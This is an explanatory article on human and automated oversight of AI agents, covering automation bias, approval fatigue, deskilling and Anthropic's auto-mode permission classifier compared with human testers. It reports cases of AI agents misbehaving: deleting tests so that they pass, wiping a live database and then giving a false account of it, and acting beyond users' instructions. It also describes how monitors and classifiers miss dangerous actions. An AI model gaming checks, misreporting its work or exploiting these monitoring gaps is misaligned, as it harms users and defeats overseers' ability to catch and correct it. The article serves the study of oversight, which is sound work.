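# Human and automated oversight of AI, and how the balance between them is shifting

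## What it means for a person to be in the loop

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, judge it, and can step in when something goes wrong. A radiologist who corrects a computer-written scan report is overseeing AI, and so is an auditor who reads the system's records a month later. AI systems now produce more work than people can read, and developers have begun to hand part of the checking to other AI systems. The part that stays with people is usually called "human in the loop", though the phrase covers arrangements that have little in common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no shared account of what oversight is, who carries it out or how to set it up.

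### Some basic terms

Most of these systems run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text they receive. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent as working in a cycle, in which it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, producing new information for the next step.

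Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want from it. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* uses a narrower term, user-alignment, for a model's tendency to follow the goals that its user specifies. The two can differ. For example, an agent told to make all the tests pass could delete the tests, which would follow the instruction literally but defeat its purpose.

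Developers produce much of this behaviour by training models on human feedback. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then shifts the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. In training on AI feedback, a model supplies some or all of the judgements, guided by rules that people wrote. Both methods assume that the rater, whether a person or a model, can recognise good work.

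A monitor is a person or program that watches a system and flags suspicious behaviour. Its miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and a false alarm is a flag on a harmless action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, a monitor that misses 10% of the bad ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones will catch 9 bad actions and raise about 100 false alarms. Roughly eleven in twelve of its alarms are false. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns designers, in a chapter of its human factors standard (FAA's *Automation* (2003)), that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system produces many false alarms, and that users then tend to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

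### In, on and out of the loop

Control engineers wrote about the human operator inside a control loop in the 1950s. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) quotes one of them, Birmingham, who valued people because they adapt and can make up for flaws in a machine's design.

Today, having a human in the loop means that an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when no human takes part in the action, though software may still check it. Under fully automated oversight, software evaluates each action, and a person sees only those the software passes on, or escalates. Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" for people who label or grade training data, which is a different job from approving what a finished system does.

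*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the agent's user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives direction and feedback but does not work on the task directly. An approver is contacted only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can build a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step. It also allows the user to be another AI agent, so an arrangement can have an approver but no human in the loop.

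### Oversight and control

Control is the power to start, limit, redirect or stop what a system does. Oversight is watching and judging what it does, with the option of stepping in. Either can exist without much of the other. A sealed test environment limits what an agent can do even when nobody is watching. An auditor who finds a mistake in last month's logs is overseeing the system, but it is too late to stop that mistake.

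*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by when each happens and where it sits in the organisation. Control happens before or during operation, through technical or operational means, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance; it detects failures, repairs them, or gives a firm reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs control as well, since an alarm for unusual behaviour is of little use if whoever hears it cannot stop the machine.

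The timing rule does not settle every case. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches a live system and intervenes, and they concede that some arrangements fit either label. Their example is an automated factory line with human inspectors at the end. Management can describe the inspectors as overseers of a separate machine, or describe the line and inspectors together as one system with humans in the loop. The goods are the same either way, but under the second description an evaluator has to test the machine and the inspectors together. Whichever label a firm uses, they argue that it should state which risk the arrangement addresses, what the person does, and how the arrangement could fail, none of which is clear from the statement that a human is in the loop.

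### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes the possible divisions of labour between a person and a computer on a scale of ten levels, a finer distinction than "in the loop" and "out of the loop". Sheridan and Verplank studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles at a time when deep water put divers at risk and nobody could build a robot able to work there alone. They proposed letting a computer run the machine for short stretches under a human supervisor. The table gives the levels in the wording of the FAA standard, slightly shortened, with the loop terms beside them.

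| Level | What the system does | Where this leaves the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if the system decides a report is necessary | Out of the loop unless the system reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Out of the loop unless the person asks |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | On the loop, if the person can still halt or undo the work |
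| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The person decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person decides and acts |
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The person does everything |

When a reviewer doesn't respond, an agent at level 5 stops and an agent at level 6 goes ahead. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to go no further than level 4, where the machine suggests and the person acts. By that rule, an agent that deletes customer records after a person clicks "approve" is already too automated, because that is level 5.

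A single number per system doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions and gives each its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. For example, a hospital could let software collect and analyse scans by itself while a doctor makes every diagnosis. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who automates one function further alters the human work in the others.

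The scale has critics, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Manheim and Homewood locate the weakness in what military theorists call orientation, which is making sense of a situation between observing it and deciding. The levels describe who decides and who acts, but indicate little about whether the person understands what is happening. Common complaints about automation, such as lost situational awareness and misplaced trust, mostly concern that understanding.

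### Seven points where a person can take part

Approval is one of at least seven points in an AI system's life at which people can be involved. They can choose its goals, write its rules, grade its outputs in training, test it before release, approve its actions, watch it run, and review the records afterwards. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) arranges its ten principles for managing agents in a similar order, from design through testing to operation. It lists human oversight last, under operation, but puts auditability under design, which makes sense because people can review records only if the builders arranged to keep them.

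A coding agent that maintains an online shop's payment software might be asked to fix a bug that charges customers twice if they press the "pay" button twice.

**Goals.** An engineer at the shop writes the task, though in a system of several agents another agent could write it. Somebody also has to decide when the problem counts as fixed. A rule that blocks any second payment within a minute also blocks a customer buying a second gift card, and the shop's managers can judge better than the agent whether that matters.

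**Rules.** The engineer lets the agent read and edit a copy of the code but not access the live customer database. Ordinary software enforces these limits without a person or model watching. Manheim and Homewood consider such control sufficient by itself only where engineers can specify every relevant situation in advance, as they can for a car's fuel injection. Engineers can't do that for payment software because it has too many unusual cases.

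**Grading in training.** Long before the shop bought the agent, the firm that developed the model had raters compare pairs of answers, perhaps including two repairs to the same fault. A model can do this rating too. A human or model rater who overlooks a subtle flaw rewards it. The shop has no part in this stage, which is one reason responsibility for an agent's mistakes tends to be spread out. OpenAI describes a hypothetical failure that several parties, including the model's developer, could have prevented.

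Before release, testers try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and run the agent on old faults with known fixes. A second model can produce far more test cases than people can. The risk is that testers, whether human or AI, concentrate on the failures that are easy to test.

**Approval.** The agent proposes a change to the live code and waits. A senior engineer reads the changed lines, or an AI overseer (a model that grades, reviews, approves or blocks another model's work) reads them and escalates the doubtful ones. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can oversee code changes in complex systems in real time, because even the active developers often do not understand the effects. They trust automated tests and formal proofs more. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for a thirty-line repair that waits until someone has read it, but it is much more convincing for an agent that rewrites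 hundreds of files while somebody watches the screen.

**Watching.** Once the new code is running, a program counts failed and duplicate payments and alerts the engineer on duty, who can halt the agent or restore the old version. A model could also watch and have the power to halt the agent. Human watching helps only if the person can notice a problem, understand it and react before it causes harm.

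**Review of records.** A month later an accountant finds that some customers still paid twice. The shop refunds them, and an engineer traces the fault through the logs, perhaps with a model that reads all of them where a person would read a sample. Review is less useful when the damage can't be undone, as with a deleted database that has no backup. It can also lead to changes to the system itself. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study behaviour over many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce law and contracts.

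### Approval on the strength of a summary

Now suppose the shop tightens its rules so that the engineer must approve every action the agent takes, but sees only a summary the agent writes.

By the definition above, the engineer is in the loop. The arrangement sits at level 5, and the engineer has complete control because nothing happens without a click. But of the task's four functions, the agent handles gathering and analysing the information alone, and the engineer decides on whatever reaches the screen. Gaube and colleagues argue that anyone who is to intervene must have enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough causal influence to take it. The engineer has the causal influence but only part of the understanding.

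A rough measure from Manheim and Homewood helps to estimate the effect of this. It multiplies coverage (the share of actions under review), detection (the share of faults that the review finds) and remediation (the share of those that someone can put right). The engineer reviews every action, and a refused action does no harm, so coverage and remediation are both 1. Suppose 40 of every 100 bad actions leave some trace in the summaries, and the engineer spots 90% of those. Detection is then 0.36, and so is the product. Perfect attention would raise it only to 0.40. A colleague who reads the actual code for half of the actions before they take effect, and spots 90% of the faults there, reaches 0.45. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the engineer will miss at least the share of bad actions that the summaries conceal, unless he or she refuses actions on mere suspicion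 and so accepts more false alarms.

The summaries are still useful because a person who reads them can catch bad decisions that the agent reports accurately. If the agent wrongly concludes that an old table of orders is unused, and its summary reads "delete the unused orders table", an engineer who knows the shop will refuse. Approval based on summaries offers little protection when the summary itself is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 *eWeek* story about a coding agent that wiped a live production database and then gave a false account of it.

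So the engineer controls the agent's actions but oversees only its summaries. Manheim and Homewood write of a "veneer of human oversight" where a person's job is to approve what an automated process has already settled, and this engineer is close to that position despite having done nothing wrong. Under the FAA standard's rules on monitoring, users should be able to see the raw data that the automation processes and should monitor critical functions independently. For the shop, that means showing the engineer the changed lines, the test results, and a command log that the agent cannot edit. Reading all of this for every action takes time, and people who face a long run of similar requests pay less attention to each. The shop could have a second model read the full record and write the summary, but the engineer would then depend on that model's account instead of the agent's.

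## Why people miss errors when they supervise automation

Even if the engineer at the online shop saw the changed lines, the test results and a trustworthy command log for every request, faults would still get through. This is because people who supervise a machine miss errors they would catch if they were doing the work themselves. Researchers studied this long before language models existed, mainly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. They describe several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a rest break helps a tired reviewer but not one who never learned the job.

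### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper on industrial plants with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist, concluded that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone still running the process by hand could do well. The argument goes as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The leftovers may be an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them.
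2. The leftovers include watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.
3. Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching screens may have become a beginner again. Failures also tend to need unusual actions, so they demand more skill than normal running does.
4. Knowledge of how a process behaves comes from controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.
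5. Good decisions depend on knowing what the process is doing right now. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm has no such time.
6. Watching fails too. Even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.
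7. The firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check it. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

One consequence is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

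Most of this applies to AI agents too. But an engineer who approves code handles a steady stream of requests, only a few of them bad, rather than watching a dial that rarely moves. Checking software is also sometimes much easier than writing it. A test can show within seconds that a repair doesn't work, though it is less help with a poor design or a hidden security flaw. However, the engineer has even less to check decisions against than the operators Bainbridge described, because their computers followed fully specified rules and a language model does not.

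### Attention when failures are rare

People have little reason to check a machine closely when it is nearly always right. Researchers call the resulting lack of checking complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people using automation with constant reliability to people using automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

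This is slightly at odds with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which concerned people who had nothing to do but watch. A likely explanation is that failures are much more frequent in laboratory sessions than in working plants. Either way, an engineer who approves an agent's actions between other tasks is in the worse of the two experimental conditions, with competing work and a machine that behaves consistently.

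### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice (commission errors).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, as Aviation Today (2000) reported. Half flew with an automated aid and half relied on the instruments alone. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those without it. Skitka's report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid, because people without one faced the same events on the same tasks. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. A firm that looked only at average results could therefore conclude that the aid was helping and miss that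 it made people worse at catching its failures.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
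|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often readers make these mistakes in clinics. No patient depended on the answers, and a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be far less accurate than those in clinical use. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but they would also give readers less reason to be suspicious.

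People can also miss problems because an automated system doesn't flag them. In a second study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share the readers caught fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included a high share of errors.

It is less clear that this effect is specific to machines. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This is compatible with Skitka's result, because Skitka compared an automated aid with no aid. The problem may be relying on advice that is hard to check, whoever gives it. If so, asking a colleague to summarise the agent's work would not remove the bias.

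### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many similar actions. Time is a simpler limit, and it applies even before fatigue sets in.

Suppose the shop's agent sends the engineer 200 approval requests a day. Reviewing them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at one minute each, or about 17 minutes at five seconds each. An engineer with an hour to spare can give each request 18 seconds. If the agent becomes twice as productive and sends 400 requests, that falls to 9 seconds. The engineer is as skilled and conscientious as before, but has to read less carefully because there are more requests.

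This is worse because bad requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is bad, the engineer sees about one per working week. An engineer who approves everything unread still makes the right decision 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner, and nothing in the daily routine shows that they have stopped reviewing.

People under this pressure use shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on individual parts of a program). Both shortcuts save a lot of time and are usually harmless, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when nobody wrote a test for the fault.

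### The out-of-the-loop problem

A reviewer can be alert and unhurried and still not understand what is going on. When people go from doing a task to watching it, they tend to lose situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of things, such as which files an agent has changed and why. They then perform worse when they have to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and it affects even people who are formally in the loop, with full power to approve or refuse.

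Agents are harder to supervise because there is a lot of relevant information, and it arrives quickly and is spread across plans, tool calls, reasoning and exchanges between components. Someone who wrote the code themselves would already know most of it.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students who had worked without AI and 29 who had used it tried to recall a line of code from their own submissions after a programming session. 85% of those without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those with AI. Only 4% of the students without AI could recall nothing, compared with 24% of those with AI, and at a later test the figures were 4% and 41%. Part of the difference may come from time spent with the code, since the students without AI took nearly twice as long on one of the tasks. Remembering a line is also not the same as understanding a program,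 but someone who can't remember what they submitted will find it harder to notice that a later change conflicts with it.

### Loss of skill

Software can now mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy, which allows a fairly direct test of Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade. In a Polish study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced such software. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

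This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so something else may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

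*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of procedures before they had the software and 30.0% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software, but the gain did not clearly last.

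Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed. A person who supervises AI every day is more like the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

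In programming, the better evidence concerns skills that people never acquire. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Most were junior, according to Anthropic, the AI developer that published the results. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are closest to a reviewer's job. The AI users were only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be chance. Those who handed the work to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who also asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had between two and seven members, who chose their own way of working, so the comparison is only suggestive.

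*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger set of experiments, three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the second trial, participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for those who had not. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Fifteen minutes of fractions with no penalty for wrong answers is very different from professional work, but the experiment shows that the effect can appear quickly.

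AI doesn't always harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. The people who benefited had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Across these trials, the harm to learning seems to come from delegating the work. This is a problem for people who supervise agents, because the purpose of an agent is to take on delegated work. It is much less certain whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry data and self-reports on that question.

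### The case against current agent design

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents makes all of these problems worse. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get a job done and also judge whether each step is safe. The more the user relies on the agent, the less they practise the judgement needed to approve its steps.

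AI systems add a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate them on signals from users, such as approvals and completed tasks. A tired user approves whatever reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage even quicker approval. This can happen without any developer intending it. Developers could weaken the loop considerably by checking whether approved repairs, for example, still worked a month later.

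Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and the studies they draw on mostly measure people who use AI, not people whose job is to oversee it. The claim that overseeing AI wears down the people who do it is therefore plausible but largely untested. Mitchell and colleagues also propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | Example | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's | Automation bias |
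| Decision design | The agent asks only about actions that need human judgement, and groups related ones | Approval fatigue |
| Behavioural monitoring | The firm tracks review times and plants known errors | Unnoticed lapses |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Fatigue |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the output | Pressure to approve |

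### Whether training, interfaces and planted errors help

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They are answering the common view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, especially with some training and better tools.

The evidence that training prevents these errors is weak. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. A more recent trial in Sánchez's review involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned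 less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether physicians without the course would have done worse. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain alert to automation bias, but this evidence suggests that people can know about the bias and still be affected by it.

Telling people they are accountable may not do much to prevent errors either. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable they held pilots of airline-type "glass-cockpit" aircraft, and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

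Regular practice without AI is better justified, because it addresses lost skill directly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She warned that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. In the shop, the engineer might repair one fault a week by hand.

Better interfaces seem to help when they make checking easy. Sánchez notes that in randomised trials AI improved detection in mammography and colonoscopy, where it can mark a spot that the doctor can inspect at once. But in a trial of 50 physicians working through complex written cases, access to a language model made no measurable difference, with median scores of 76% with it and 74% without. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Persuasive explanations may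 also raise trust without helping people tell correct answers from wrong ones. By this reasoning, a failing test beside the relevant line of code should help an engineer more than three paragraphs on why the change is safe.

Friction also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to curb overreliance. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. A reviewer who must write down a verdict before seeing the agent's could have the same problem.

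Planted errors are perhaps the most promising remedy, because they both encourage attention and measure it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people notice more failures when the automation's reliability varies, which gives some indirect support. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to artificially raise a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce that risk by telling the engineer that some requests are tests and making sure those tests never reach the live code.

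At four planted errors a day, the engineer would see 20 a week, which would take 20 minutes at a minute each. If the engineer misses 5 of the 20, the estimated miss rate is 25%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. After four weeks at the same miss rate, the range narrows to about 17% to 35%, which is precise enough to justify a change in workload. These figures measure how often the engineer misses errors that somebody thought to plant, and real errors may be subtler.

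None of this gives the engineer more time. Reading 200 requests properly still takes more than three hours, so the surest way to improve the reading is to send the engineer fewer requests. If software settles 180 and passes on 20, the engineer can spend a full minute on each and finish in 20 minutes. But the engineer never sees the other 180, so the shop relies on whatever sorted them.

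## AI reviewers compared with human approvers

Coding agents now come with software that does this kind of sorting. Previously, the usual safeguard was a permission prompt, and the user decided on each command. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a mode for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in which a second model makes most of those decisions. Anthropic also compared its model directly with human approvers, so coding provides the clearest evidence on what happens when an AI reviewer replaces a person.

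### How auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. The launch note, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though scripted sessions still started in manual mode.

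Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later with version control, the software that records changes to code.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the action may run.

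The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes tool output, where an outsider could have planted instructions. The engineer at the online shop, by contrast, saw the agent's account but not its actions. The drawback of removing this material is that the classifier lacks context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

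More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The user can authorise an action that would otherwise break a rule, but only if the request covers that action. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

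The classifier works in two steps. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower check in which the model reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second check raised the miss rate for dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

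When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the session returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that auto mode never approves by itself, such as deleting certain critical folders. Otherwise, no person sees the actions that the classifier allows, so oversight is automated except for these escalations.

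### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

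The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the gap, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

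Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding the person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point, while adding the classifier to the person raises it by 76 points.

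The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where their help was most needed. They caught only 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

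At the online shop, about one request a week is bad, so a classifier that misses 11% of bad requests would let one through about every nine weeks. If the engineer also read all 200 requests a day, took 18 seconds to read each, and caught 5% of the bad ones the classifier missed, this would stop one more bad request in a little over three years, after almost 900 hours of reading. An engineer who read carefully would catch more, but few of the testers seem to have read carefully.

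### Real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

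This supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but more weakly. Users chose their own mode, so those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would not reflect the overall rates well if the safety systems flagged the two modes differently.

Apollo Research, a UK firm that tests AI systems, spent two weeks looking for harmful actions that the classifier would allow. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of cases that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the cases were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Software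 has a practical advantage here, because a developer can correct a weakness in every copy of a classifier at once, whereas the evidence on training people to resist automation bias is poor.

### How far the results carry over

The testers had little reason to care about the code, and a developer whose own database was at stake might read more closely. However, knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. The study also measured only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. The best published figure for that rate is the 0.4% from March. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an article explaining why it made that product the default.

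The comparison is with typical users, many of whom had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain shell commands. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sound advice only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

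A bigger limitation is that a clearly dangerous command is easy to define. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job when several similar jobs were running, some of them other people's. Of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, 115 (81%) went ahead. The classifier never saw 51 of those because they were file edits inside the project. It allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did see, and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones it saw.

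| Test | What the classifier had to recognise | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic harmful actions | 7% |
| August study | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's March tests | Real actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 70% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, and Ji and colleagues note that their figure isn't comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. But the results vary too widely for a single miss rate to describe the classifier. Ji and colleagues didn't test human approvers on the same requests. People might do much better on them than in the August study, because users know which task they intended.

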